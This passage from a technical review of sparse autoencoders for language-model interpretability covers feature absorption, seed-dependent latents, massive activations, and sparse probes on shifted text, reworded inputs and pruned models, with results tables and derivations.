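| Width | k | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| 2,048 | 32 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 131,072 | 128 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

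At the middle width, a separate latent fired on 87% of the "ab" words, and its decoder direction contained much of the general "a" direction. Chanin and colleagues call this pattern absorption. At the largest width, the "a" latent fired on nearly all of these words, although the SAE had separate latents for "ab", "ap" and the others.

But $k$ rises along with width in the table. When Peng and colleagues gave the smaller SAEs a $k$ of 128 as well, the dip at medium widths disappeared. They conclude that too low a $k$ may be the main cause of the missing general latents.

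### Why the two sets of results differ

The difference in $k$ explains part of the disagreement. Karvonen and colleagues compared widths at similar L0 values and found more absorption in wider SAEs. Peng and colleagues raised $k$ fourfold between the narrowest and widest SAEs, and a higher L0 reduces absorption in both studies. Their $k$ may have been especially high for the letter test, because a single word's embedding probably contains fewer features than a paragraph's.

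The measure probably explains much of the rest, because a latent can keep a fairly high F1 despite absorption. Peng and colleagues count a parent–child pair as recovered if the F1 for each is above 0.6. A latent with no false positives passes this test even if it misses 57% of the cases it should fire on. Latent 6510 in Gemma, with its F1 of 0.81, would count as a recovered "starts with S" latent even though a latent for "short" has absorbed part of that feature. Similarly, in SAEBench, the widest ReLU SAEs with an L0 above 200 were the best at detecting concepts with a single latent, even though ReLU had the most absorption.

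Choosing the best activation threshold for each latent also helps SAEs with a high L0. In Gemma Scope, these SAEs typically erred by firing on the wrong words, and a higher threshold removes the weakest of these false activations.

Peng and colleagues also found 114,762 pairs of latents in their largest SAE for one model in which the broader latent usually fires when the narrower one does. Complete absorption would make that impossible, so many general latents evidently remain active alongside specific ones. However, the search only accepted pairs in which the broader latent fired in at least about 70% of the narrower one's cases. It would have missed any pair with severe absorption, so the count doesn't measure how common such pairs are.

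The use of embedding models is a less convincing explanation by itself, since absorption also occurred in the SAE with 2,048 latents trained on embeddings, but it could still affect how much absorption occurs. In Gemma, the absorbing latents mostly responded to individual words, which appear repeatedly when an SAE is trained on the residual stream. An SAE trained on embeddings of whole texts may have fewer such latents. Peng and colleagues have not tested their predictions on residual streams but call this a natural next step.

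## Features that change with the training seed

Tests of absorption need concepts that someone has labelled. Cross-seed sharing needs no labels, only a second SAE trained from another random seed.

### Matching latents between runs

The order of an SAE's latents is arbitrary, so researchers compare two SAEs by matching the directions of their latents. They usually count a latent as shared if its decoder direction has a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (an angle of about 45 degrees or less) with that of some latent in the other SAE.

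Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, used a stricter rule. They matched each latent to a unique partner in the other SAE, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. A latent counted as shared only if it had the same partner both times and both similarities were at least 0.7. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that letting several latents share a partner barely changes which latents have a match.

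*Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that its training runs were robust to a change of seed across several layers and sparsity coefficients, though it compared only two seeds. Paulo and Belrose later found TopK SAEs to be much less robust. They trained on the same text in the same order, so only the initial weights differed. Two SAEs with 32,768 latents, trained on a feedforward layer of Pythia-160M, shared 42% of their latents. On Llama 3 8B, SAEs with about 131,000 latents shared only 30%. Greater SAE width may explain much of that difference, because sharing also fell with width on Pythia.

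Comparing more seeds reduced the share of unmatched latents only slowly. With nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in each had no counterpart in any of the other eight. These latents were usually rarer and harder to explain, but some had a clear meaning. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. The latent matched to it in another SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to small groups of characters inside longer words. A single training run can therefore miss concepts that another run finds.

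On GPT-2, ReLU and gated SAEs trained with an L1 loss also shared more latents across seeds than TopK SAEs, and the advantage of ReLU remained at similar sparsity. The Gemma Scope team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in its public collection started from the same seed, so that collection can't be used to check such results.

### One direction with most of the variance

In many language models, a few entries of the residual stream take very large values at a few tokens, often the first one in a text. These massive activations attract attention from other tokens, largely regardless of the text's content. They also make the activation vectors vary mostly along a single direction, the first principal component (PC1).

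Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that the first principal component (PC1) accounted for 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten models. They trained TopK SAEs on these layers with $k=64$ and ranked the latents by how much the language model's prediction loss rose when each was switched off. In GPT-2, Qwen-2.5-7B and three Pythia models, only about 2 to 7 of the 50 most important latents had a match in another run, compared with the 23 to 31 expected among 50 random latents.

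The explanation is that TopK has many equally good ways to rebuild a single direction. Let $v$ be PC1 and $u$ any direction perpendicular to it, both of length 1. One latent along $v$ can rebuild the vector $a v$ by firing at $a$. Two latents can also do it, with the directions

$$d_{\pm} = \cos\theta\, v \pm \sin\theta\, u$$

if each fires at $a/(2\cos\theta)$. Their $u$ components cancel, so the reconstruction is perfect for any angle $\theta$ below 90° and any choice of $u$. At 60°, each latent fires at $a$. If another seed leads to a different perpendicular direction in place of $u$, its two latents have a cosine similarity of only 0.25 with the first two, far below the threshold for a match. As long as $k$ has room for both latents, the TopK loss gives no reason to prefer one solution to another.

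Cancellation also makes these latents look more important than they are. In the 60° example, switching off one latent leaves the other's $u$ component uncancelled, and the squared error is $a^2$, as large as if both were off. Delisle and Tan checked this on trained SAEs by removing only the part of each top-50 latent perpendicular to PC1. The SAE still rebuilt PC1 correctly, but in four models the removal did 88–100% as much damage as removing the whole latent.

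Only 38 to 106 latents per model, about 1% of those in use, help rebuild PC1 this way. But researchers tracing a model's computation often pick latents by ablation, and most of the latents they pick will come from this group.

### Five designs compared

Delisle and Tan repeated the test with other designs, aiming for an L0 near 64. The table gives the percentage of the 50 most important latents that had a match in another run.

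| Model | Variance along PC1 | TopK | BatchTopK | JumpReLU | Gated | ReLU with L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 97.0% | 5.5 | 17.5 | 11.5 | 11 | 100 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 6 | 33 | 32 | 47 | 97 |
| Pythia-160M | 93.4% | 9 | 9.5 | 14.5 | 87 | 96.5 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.4% | 10 | 14 | 12 | 86 | 98.5 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.7% | 10 | 18 | 26 | 15 | 97 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.9% | 56 | 62 | 61 | 99 | 97 |
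| Gemma-2-2B | 78.1% | 80.5 | 72.5 | 76 | 79 | 97 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 70.0% | 90 | 90 | 75 | 63 | 95 |

ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty did well on every model. Their L0 ranged from 49 to 74 in these runs, but a second comparison with ReLU L0 values between 58 and 63 gave almost the same result. In the second comparison, ReLU scored 99.1% on GPT-2 and TopK scored 5.8%.

In the two Gemma models, where PC1 is less dominant, the top latents recurred more often than the average latent under every design. Llama falls in between because its massive activations occur mainly at the beginning-of-text token and the latents that reconstruct PC1 fire almost only there.

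The results for gated SAEs are too erratic to rank the design. On Pythia-6.9B, raising the penalty coefficient from 7 to 8 lowered L0 from about 70 to 58 and raised sharing from 15% to 77%. One Qwen run failed outright. The JumpReLU column also needs a qualification because these SAEs periodically reset their thresholds from the data, while the original design learns them by gradient descent.

Across all latents, the gap between designs is smaller but still clear. On GPT-2, ReLU SAEs shared 78% of their latents across seeds, and the other designs shared 41–47%. On Gemma-2-2B, the figures were 71% for ReLU and 57–61% for the others. L1's advantage therefore doesn't depend entirely on massive activations, which explain why the top-ranked latents change with the seed but not why about half of all latents in the other designs do.

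### High scores that hide large errors

A dominant direction also distorts variance explained, a standard measure of reconstruction fidelity. If PC1 holds a share $w$ of the variance, the unexplained share $U$ is a weighted average:

$$U_{\text{total}} = w\,U_{\text{PC1}} + (1-w)\,U_{\text{rest}}$$

The SAEs reconstructed PC1 almost perfectly, so $U_{\text{rest}}$ was close to $U_{\text{total}}/(1-w)$. On GPT-2, they failed to explain 0.44% of the total variance but 14% of the variance outside PC1. On Qwen-2.5-7B, they failed to explain 0.04% of the total variance but 33% of the variance outside PC1.

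Almost all the remaining error lies outside PC1, so the overall score can still rank SAEs trained on the same activations, but its absolute level is misleading. Most public SAEs that Delisle and Tan checked were less affected. The typical error outside PC1 was only 2–5% higher than the overall error in Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs, but about twice the overall error in Gemma Scope 2. Rescaling each activation vector before training, as OpenAI did, largely removes the distortion.

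### Adding an L1 penalty

In the two-latent example, the activations sum to $a/\cos\theta$. This sum is lowest at $\theta = 0$, where both latents point along PC1, so an L1 penalty should make different seeds agree. Delisle and Tan added an L1 penalty to the TopK loss on GPT-2 and raised its coefficient in steps from 0 to 0.3. Sharing across seeds rose from 6.4% to 94.9% among the top 50 latents and from 46% to 57% among all latents. L0 fell only from 64.0 to 63.5, and reconstruction outside PC1 improved very slightly.

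The same remedy worked for gated SAEs on GPT-2, where sharing rose from 11% to 98%. The ordinary gated penalty does not affect the parameters that only set activation strength. In a control run with a coefficient of 0.1, applying the new penalty only to those parameters raised sharing to 89%, while applying it only through the shared encoder left sharing at 10%. This is good evidence that unpenalised activation strengths cause the low sharing in these SAEs.

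The repaired latents are reproducible but may still contain some of PC1. The number of TopK latents partly aligned with PC1 rose from 65 to about 1,300 per SAE, and such latents still made up 73% of the top 50. Delisle and Tan found that these latents matched between seeds even with PC1 removed from their directions, so a shared PC1 component doesn't fully explain the improvement.

Too strong a penalty worsens reconstruction. On Pythia-1.4B, a coefficient of 0.1 brought sharing among the top 50 latents to 94% without worsening reconstruction. At a coefficient of 3, L0 fell to about 50 and the error outside PC1 rose by a fifth. The right value also depends on the training set-up. In a separate series of GPT-2 runs that limited gradient size, a coefficient of 0.3 left only about 50 latents in use, and the SAE reconstructed nothing outside PC1.

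### Removing the dominant direction

The alternative is to subtract the PC1 component from each activation vector, train the SAE on the rest, and add the component back to the reconstruction. This raised the percentage of top latents shared across seeds from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5% in the models where those latents had been less reproducible than average, and from 87% to 93.5% on Gemma-2-2B.

Reconstruction outside PC1 improved in every model tested, by 0.8% to 34%. On tokens with massive activations, a standard SAE used about 63 of its 64 active latents on directions partly aligned with PC1. The method adds one number per token outside the sparsity budget, but most of the gain remained when Delisle and Tan lowered $k$ to 63 to compensate.

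A larger drawback is that the SAE no longer represents PC1, which the language model depends on. Replacing the PC1 component with its average raised Qwen's prediction loss from 2.6 to 8.4. Automated explanations of the top latents also became less accurate on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, though they improved on GPT-2, Qwen and the Pythia models tested. Across the whole dictionary, the share of latents in common between seeds hardly changed in most models, and on GPT-2 it fell slightly, from 47% to 44%.

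Anyone with an existing SAE can get much of the benefit without retraining it. Excluding latents aligned with PC1 from the importance ranking removes at most 4% of the latents and gives a top 50 with 77.5–96% sharing. On GPT-2, ignoring the first token of each text when ranking the latents was enough to raise sharing from 5.5% to 70%.

### What changing L0 does

All these comparisons keep L0 near 64, so they provide little evidence about the effect of sparsity. Delisle and Tan also trained GPT-2 SAEs with $k=32$ and $k=128$, but for these they counted only the latents that reconstruct PC1. The median count was 35 at $k=32$, 65 at $k=64$ and about 70 at $k=128$.

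Gerasimov and colleagues varied L0 directly. They trained many SAEs with 16,384 latents on layer 7 of GPT-2, changing only the initial weights. They call a latent stable if at least 95% of the other runs contain a matching latent, and unstable if at most 5% do.

| Design | L0 | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 48 | 0.882 | 8.0% | 56.0% |
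| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.7% | 52.3% |
| JumpReLU | 29 | 0.841 | 4.9% | 62.4% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| ReLU with L1 | 91 | 0.856 | 0.6% | 76.4% |

Raising $k$ made TopK SAEs less reproducible, as Paulo and Belrose had also found on Pythia. A larger $k$ probably allows more ways to combine latents into equally good reconstructions. Changing L0 made little difference for JumpReLU SAEs. When a JumpReLU SAE and a TopK SAE both had 0.902 variance explained, the JumpReLU SAE had a third as many unstable latents, so better reconstruction doesn't always mean less stability.

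Delisle and Tan found JumpReLU about as unstable as TopK, which conflicts with the result from Gerasimov and colleagues. The difference may come from the training loss. Gerasimov and colleagues say their JumpReLU loss includes an L1-style term, which they suggest helps stability, whereas the original JumpReLU design penalises only the number of active latents.

The language model and the layer can matter as much as the SAE's design. With TopK SAEs of the same width, the share of unstable features was 22% at layer 4 of GPT-2 and 3% at layer 10. On Gemma 2 2B, it was between 0.5% and 4% at the three layers tested. Longer training reduced the share at first, but on GPT-2 it levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

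### Unstable latents in a stable region

In GPT-2, unstable latents responded mostly to surface patterns, such as words that begin with "Tro", so they are not simply noise. They fired less than half as often as stable latents, which more often responded to phrases or grammatical roles. Switching off unstable latents did much less damage than switching off a quarter as many stable ones.

This is compatible with the finding that the most important latents are the least reproducible, because that finding concerns about 1% of latents, while Gerasimov and colleagues switched off large random samples. Delisle and Tan also found that, across all latents, the more important ones were slightly more reproducible.

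The individual directions change with the seed but stay in roughly the same region of the activation space. Gerasimov and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise unstable latents from their decoder directions alone, and it worked almost as well on an SAE from another seed. The unstable directions also spread over only about 59–65% of the available dimensions, compared with 80% for equally large sets of stable ones. That is still a large region, so part of the overlap between seeds would occur by chance.

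An artificial dataset shows how this can happen. It had 100 features in 32 dimensions, and 20 of them lay in a single two-dimensional plane. TopK SAEs recovered the other 80 under nearly every seed. The latents for the plane had only about a 25% chance of reappearing, because many sets of directions can describe the same plane. The experiment shows that packing features into a plane is enough to make latents unstable, but Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that this explains every unstable latent in a language model.

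If SAEs trained with different seeds learn different directions from the same region, combining several runs should help. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 that recurred most often, and briefly trained the result. The new SAE was much more stable and reconstructed about as well as the originals, but the method requires training several SAEs first. In 2024, Marks, Paren and colleagues had tried aligning SAEs during training, and Paulo and Belrose report that forcing two TopK SAEs with different seeds to agree improved them.

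### More training data

In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) asked how much text an SAE needs before its latents stabilize. They compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million, using the strict rule that requires both encoder and decoder to match. On Gemma 2 2B, the share of matched latents rose as training data increased, from 2% to 17% to 29% for BatchTopK and from 28% to 41% to 47% for ReLU. ReLU also had a higher share of matched latents than BatchTopK on Qwen3-8B and Pythia-160M.

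Massive activations are unlikely to explain this gap, because the training code dropped start-of-text markers and unusually large activations. Differences in L0 might explain it. Some of Ghosh and colleagues' ReLU SAEs on Gemma had an L0 above 900, compared with 80 or 160 for BatchTopK, and they don't break the matches down by L0. This also isn't a clean test of seeds. Two of the paper's three example matched pairs have the same index number in both SAEs, which suggests that the runs started from the same weights.

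Reconstruction settled much earlier than the individual latents did. At 25 million tokens, it was already close to the reference, although most BatchTopK latents had no strict match. An SAE can therefore reach near-final reconstruction, the usual measure of training progress, while its individual latents are still changing.

### Reproducible latents can still absorb

The L1 penalty that makes latents reproducible also rewards absorption, and one inequality accounts for both effects. If latents with directions of length 1 exactly rebuild a vector $x$, their activations satisfy

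$$\sum_j f_j \ge \lVert x \rVert$$

with equality only if every active latent points along $x$. When $x$ lies along PC1, the cheapest solution is a latent along PC1, which every seed can find. On the word "short", where $x$ is $p + c$, it is the single latent of complete absorption.

With a strict hierarchy and fixed feature strengths, even a weak penalty favours absorption. When strengths vary, the small coefficients used in the repair may add little absorption, but Delisle and Tan didn't measure it. ReLU SAEs had the most absorption in SAEBench, partly because of how the test scores weak activations.

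Lowering L0 in TopK SAEs creates a similar conflict, since it makes latents more reproducible across seeds but increases absorption. Paulo and Belrose argued from this that absorption is not the main cause of seed dependence. If it were, raising $k$, which reduces absorption, should have increased the overlap between runs.

Measuring cross-seed sharing could fail to reveal absorption even if only one of two SAEs had it. If one SAE learns a clean "short" latent along $c$ and the other learns an absorbed one along $p + c$, their cosine similarity is 0.71, just enough to count as a match. The two "starts with S" latents have identical decoder directions, so they also match, although the one in the second SAE does not activate on "short".

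There is little direct evidence on both problems in the same SAEs. Paulo and Belrose looked for absorption in the SAEs they compared across seeds and found none, but they warn that the test was designed for the residual stream and may not work on feedforward layers. Gerasimov and colleagues ran several SAEBench tests on their pooled SAE, but not the one for absorption.

Ghosh and colleagues measured both absorption and matching, but compared SAEs trained on different amounts of data instead of different seeds. For ReLU SAEs on Gemma, the absorption score was 0.098 higher at 500 million tokens than at 5 million, and 0.030 higher than at 50 million. With more data, the latents came to resemble those of a reference SAE that absorbed more. For BatchTopK, the differences in absorption were not statistically significant.

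Removing PC1 adds no penalty on activation strength, so it avoids the incentive to absorb that the L1 repair introduces. This makes it the safer repair for a TopK SAE on a model with massive activations, until someone measures absorption in SAEs with the L1 penalty.

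## Features that fail when inputs or the model change

Changing the seed matters when someone retrains an SAE, but people more often apply an existing SAE to new text, reworded prompts or an altered language model.

### Detectors built from latents and from activations

To test latents on new text, researchers build two detectors for a labelled concept, train both on the same examples, and compare them on examples of a different kind. One detector is a linear probe on the language model's raw activations. The other is a sparse probe, which uses only a small set $I$ of latents, typically those whose average activations differ most between positive and negative examples. Their scores are

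$$s_{\text{raw}} = w \cdot x + b, \qquad s_{\text{sparse}} = \sum_{i \in I} v_i f_i + b'$$

The activation vector $x$ is the SAE's reconstruction $\hat{x}$ plus an error $e$, so the raw probe's score also has a form in terms of latents:

$$w \cdot x = \sum_i (w \cdot d_i)\, f_i + w \cdot b_{\text{dec}} + w \cdot e$$

A sparse probe can therefore do worse because the concept depends on more latents than the probe uses, or because the relevant information is in the error $e$, not in the latents. A linear probe trained on $\hat{x}$ helps distinguish these explanations because it can use every latent but not $e$.

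Many researchers expected sparse probes to do slightly worse than raw probes on familiar text and better on new text. A raw probe has thousands of weights, so it can fit accidental patterns in its training examples. A probe that uses only a handful of meaningful latents should fit fewer such patterns.

### Text unlike the training examples

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), sparse probes on a Gemma Scope SAE for Gemma 2 9B often did worse than logistic regression on the raw activations when the test examples differed from the training examples. The comparison used eight datasets. In three, the task was to detect a phrase such as "living room", and the test sentences were in another language. Three others concerned historical figures, with altered names or cartoon characters in the test examples. The last two used extreme cases of grammaticality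 and logical entailment.

One latent detected "living room" in English almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.99. AUC is the probability that a detector scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. On French sentences, the latent's AUC was 0.64, and it did not fire on the French translation of the phrase. Of the eight latents that best separated the English examples, the one with the highest AUC on the French text had a description about laboratory equipment.

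Accidental patterns explain only a little of the drop on shifted text. For three tasks where the sparse probes had done poorly, Kantamneni and colleagues had a language model rank eight latents by relevance. Keeping only the top-ranked latent raised AUC by 0.024 on the "living room" task and 0.052 on the entailment task, and did not help on the third. These gains were much smaller than the gap between familiar and shifted text. Most of the drop seems to occur because relevant latents do not respond to the new examples.

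This test used only one SAE, a JumpReLU with about 131,000 latents and an L0 of 114. On familiar text, a higher L0 gave better probes, while width hardly mattered. An SAE of the same width with an L0 of 193 was available for that layer, but the team used the one with public descriptions of its latents. A higher L0 might have narrowed the gap. The team also compared eight designs on Gemma 2 2B. Newer ones did slightly better, but the improvement was not statistically significant in standard conditions. That comparison does not rank the designs on shifted text.

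In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported similar results on a task closer to monitoring, detecting whether a user's request is harmful. They trained probes on Gemma 2 9B's activations from 4,046 requests. The 3,850 shifted examples came from other datasets and included new jailbreaks (wordings meant to make a model comply with harmful requests). They also included harmless requests about harmful-looking text, such as one for synonyms of its key words.

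The raw probe had an AUC above 0.999 even on the shifted examples. Single latents could not fit even the training examples. Probes on about 20 latents fit those and did well on new examples of the same kind, but they were clearly worse on the shifted ones. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap to the raw probe.

Smith and colleagues also trained linear probes on the reconstructions. Compared with probes on the raw activations, these lost 0.0018 in AUC on familiar examples and 0.048 on shifted ones, so an evaluation on familiar text alone would have missed almost all of the problem. After further training on chat data, the loss on shifted examples was still 0.039. Part of the problem therefore remains even when a probe can use every latent.

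The comparison was slightly unfair to the SAEs because the team had used them to clean the data, which probably helped the raw probe too. For example, one latent that separated the two classes well seemed to respond to question marks, which revealed that only the harmless examples included questions. The probing experiments used JumpReLU SAEs, so they do not show whether another architecture would transfer better.

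### Three designs on shifted images

Some evidence on architecture comes from vision models. In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) trained ReLU, TopK and gated SAEs on the outputs of three image encoders, DINOv2, CLIP and a ResNet. They trained linear classifiers to recognise the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a standard photo collection, and tested the classifiers on other images of the same kinds of objects. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when a classifier used SAE latents instead of the encoder's own output.

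| Encoder | Familiar photos | New photos | Sketches | Deliberately hard photos | Artistic renditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | +0.6 | +0.5 | +1.2 | +3.6 | −8.8 |
| CLIP | +2.2 | +2.4 | +0.3 | −2.5 | −1.8 |
| ResNet | −1.9 | −2.2 | −3.4 | −2.4 | −4.1 |

Olson and colleagues' results on shifted data are mixed, although they conclude that SAE latents improve performance on it. DINOv2's accuracy rose on three of the four shifted datasets but fell sharply on the fourth. Averaged over all four, accuracy fell by 0.9 points for DINOv2, 0.4 for CLIP and 3.0 for the ResNet.

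Classification accuracy differed little among the three architectures, though TopK SAEs reconstructed unfamiliar images well. High sparsity reduced accuracy with the CLIP encoder, but accuracy with the DINOv2 encoder was robust across a wide range of sparsity levels.

These classifiers could use all the latents, whereas the sparse probes on language models used only a few. The SAEs were also trained on the same photos as the classifiers. The study is therefore better evidence of whether the full set of latents keeps useful information than of whether a single latent keeps its meaning.

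### Latents that miss similar texts

A latent can also fail to fire on ordinary text that closely resembles text it does fire on. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, collected 15 passages on which a latent fired and had a language model write 10 similar ones. The latent's sensitivity is the share of the new passages on which it fires. The method doesn't use a written description of the latent, so a poor description cannot lower the score.

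In a Gemma Scope SAE with about a million latents and an L0 of 107, most latents scored well on sensitivity, but interpretable latents were not always sensitive. Of 1,347 latents that an automated test rated highly interpretable, 82 fired on no more than half of the new passages, and 23 on no more than a fifth.

Tian and colleagues tested whether the latents had failed to fire because the new passages were bad imitations. They showed people 62 passages on which a latent had failed to fire, mixed with real examples and passages written for other latents. The raters judged 79% of the 62 to be indistinguishable from the latent's examples, compared with 83% of the real examples. Most of the failures were therefore caused by the latents rather than by bad imitations.

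Wider SAEs had lower average sensitivity, both in Gemma Scope and in all seven SAE variants tested, so the choice of architecture does not seem to prevent the decline. Among the Gemma Scope SAEs, whose L0 ranged from 20 to 200, sensitivity increased slightly with "sparsity". The paper uses that word elsewhere for the L0 value, so sensitivity probably increased with L0.

One weakness of the width comparison is that Tian and colleagues excluded a larger share of latents from the wider SAEs. They removed rare latents and those that often failed to fire on shortened versions of their own examples. This excluded 51% of the sampled latents in Gemma Scope SAEs with 65,000 latents and 79% in those with a million. The remaining latents are probably simpler than average.

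Absorption is one cause of low sensitivity, but this test would often miss it. A "starts with S" latent that fails only on "short" would score close to 1, because few of the new passages would depend on that word.

### A single changed word

In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) made smaller changes. They replaced one word in a short text with a synonym and compared the most active latents before and after the replacement. They took the latents at the end of the prompt, following an added phrase that led the model to summarise the text.

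On average, 66% to 73% of the latents stayed the same. None of the individually tracked latents, which included the most strongly active ones, switched on or off, so the changes must have been among other latents. Someone who reads only the strongest latents would therefore notice little change.

The overlap was slightly lower in wider SAEs, falling from 73.4% to 70.9% between the two widths tested on Gemma 2 2B and from 71.5% to 68.7% on Gemma 2 9B. It was lowest, at 66.2%, for a TopK SAE on Llama 3 8B. The Gemma SAEs all used JumpReLU, so this comparison can't separate the effect of the architecture from that of the language model.

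Deliberately chosen changes disrupted the latents much more. When Li and colleagues searched for the single token that would have the largest effect, the overlap with the original latents fell to roughly 20–30%. They could also switch off about 90% of the individual latents they selected. Linear probes on the raw activations still identified the general subject of almost all the altered texts. The share of texts they missed rose by 0 to 4.5 percentage points, depending on the model and dataset.

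Li and colleagues take this as evidence that the weakness lies in the SAE and not in the language model. But the comparison is uneven, because each probe detects one broad property, such as whether a prompt is harmful, while the list of latents also reflects details that a new token may change. The search also targeted only the latents. A fairer test would attack both the latents and the probes, or train a probe for the same property on the latents and see whether it still works under attack.

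### SAEs on pruned models

Pruning changes the language model while the input text stays the same. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* tests pretrained SAEs on four models after up to half of the models' weights are deleted, without retraining either. Magnitude pruning deletes the smallest weights. Two newer methods, Wanda and SparseGPT, also consider the inputs that each weight multiplies.

Besides absorption, the study measures the effects of switching latents off. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) tests whether switching latents off can stop a classifier from using an irrelevant clue, such as a person's gender when predicting their profession. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) tests whether switching off the latents for one concept impairs detection of that concept without affecting detection of others. Higher scores are better on both tests. The table gives averages over all layers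 of Gemma 2 2B, with half of the weights deleted.

| Pruning | Variance explained | Absorption score | SCR | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.881 | 0.084 | 0.284 | 0.045 |
| Magnitude | 0.793 | 0.080 | 0.182 | 0.013 |
| Wanda | 0.863 | 0.079 | 0.250 | 0.033 |
| SparseGPT | 0.847 | 0.083 | 0.230 | 0.033 |

After magnitude pruning, the variance explained fell by a tenth, SCR by about a third and TPP by about 70%. Reconstruction quality therefore understates how much usefulness the latents lost. The middle layers were affected most.

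The paper explains the differences between methods by how far pruning moves the activations. If pruning changes a layer's weight matrix by $\Delta W$, an input $x_{\text{in}}$ produces an activation that differs by $\Delta W x_{\text{in}}$. Let $\varepsilon$ be the root-mean-square length of this change. Suppose also that moving the SAE's input by some distance moves its output by at most $L$ times that distance. The root-mean-square reconstruction error $E$ then satisfies

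$$E_{\text{after}} \le E_{\text{before}} + (1+L)\,\varepsilon$$

because the vector to reconstruct moves by $\varepsilon$ and the SAE's output by at most $L\varepsilon$. In Gemma 2 2B, $\varepsilon^2$ was roughly twice as large for magnitude pruning as for the other two methods, which fits their smaller effect on the SAEs. But SparseGPT moved the activations slightly less than Wanda and still did more damage on most measures, so the bound does not predict the full order.

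The bound assumes a finite $L$, which exists for ReLU SAEs because their output changes gradually with the input. A JumpReLU latent jumps from zero to its threshold value, so an arbitrarily small change in the input can change the output by a fixed amount, and no finite $L$ exists. The same happens in TopK SAEs when one latent replaces another in the top $k$. The bound therefore does not strictly cover the Gemma Scope SAEs in the main experiment. It suggests that ReLU SAEs might be less sensitive to small input changes, but the study did not vary the architecture or L0.

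Pruning also badly damaged the models. After Wanda deleted half of its weights, Gemma 2 2B had a perplexity of 212, meaning it was as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing evenly among 212 options. Some features may have weakened or disappeared from the model, in which case even a perfect SAE could not have recovered them. Training new SAEs on the pruned models would help separate the two explanations, but the paper leaves this to future work.

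### Whether absorption is the cause

Narayanaswamy and colleagues suggest that absorption and failure on new text both arise because the training objective specifies too little. The objective rewards good reconstruction from few latents, and in their view an SAE can achieve this by relying on whatever happens to occur together in the training text. Such shortcuts can absorb a general feature and can also stop working when the text changes.

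The "living room" latent illustrates how absorption could cause such a failure. Suppose the language model has a general feature $p$ for "living room" in any language, and a feature $c$ for the English phrase. If the English latent has absorbed the general one, its decoder direction is $c + p$, and the general latent does not fire on English text. A sparse probe trained on English examples would select the English latent and give no weight to the general one, so its output would not change when the general latent fires on French text. A raw probe could still respond to $p$ in both languages.

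Kantamneni and colleagues do not report looking for a general latent that fires on the French phrase. If there isn't one, the explanation would be different, and the SAE might have separate latents for each language or no latent for the French phrase.

Absorption does not explain the reconstruction results of Smith and colleagues well. In the example, the reconstruction contains $p$ whether the text is English or French, because absorption only changes which latent supplies it. A probe on the reconstruction should therefore transfer well, but these probes lost 0.048 in AUC on the shifted examples. Absorption can cause some reconstruction error when features vary in strength or appear in new combinations, but information missing from the reconstruction is a more direct explanation.

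Some features may have no latent and so end up largely in the reconstruction error. On synthetic data, Korznikov and colleagues showed that SAEs can miss most features and still explain about 71% of the variance. If this also happens in language models, it could explain why the loss was so small on familiar text. Familiar text probably contains many clues that a request is harmful, so a probe can still work without a few of them. Fewer clues remain reliable on shifted text, and the reconstruction may lack some of those. The improvement from training on chat data also fits this account, since the original SAEs had not been trained on the model's own chat responses.

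Sparse probes may also lose because the probes they are compared with are too strong. One reader of *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and Engels's forum summary of their study, replied that even an ideal SAE might lose to supervised probes. A raw probe can combine many directions to match the labels, while a sparse probe depends on the concept corresponding to a few latents. The reader also objected to testing every concept at the same layer, because a concept that takes many features there may take few at another layer. Smith and colleagues similarly suggest that "harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts in the model.

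This could explain much of the gap for sparse probes, but not the loss for probes on reconstructions, which also had labels and could combine as many directions as probes on raw activations. The published results do not show how much of the sparse probes' loss comes from missing information and how much from using too few latents.

The pruning results show that latents can become much less useful without any increase in average absorption. This is weaker evidence against a common cause of absorption and brittleness than it seems, because much of an SAE's absorption is built into its weights, which stayed fixed. After magnitude pruning, the absorption score also rose by about a fifth in the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B but fell from 0.172 to 0.076 at the last layer, and the average obscures these opposite changes.

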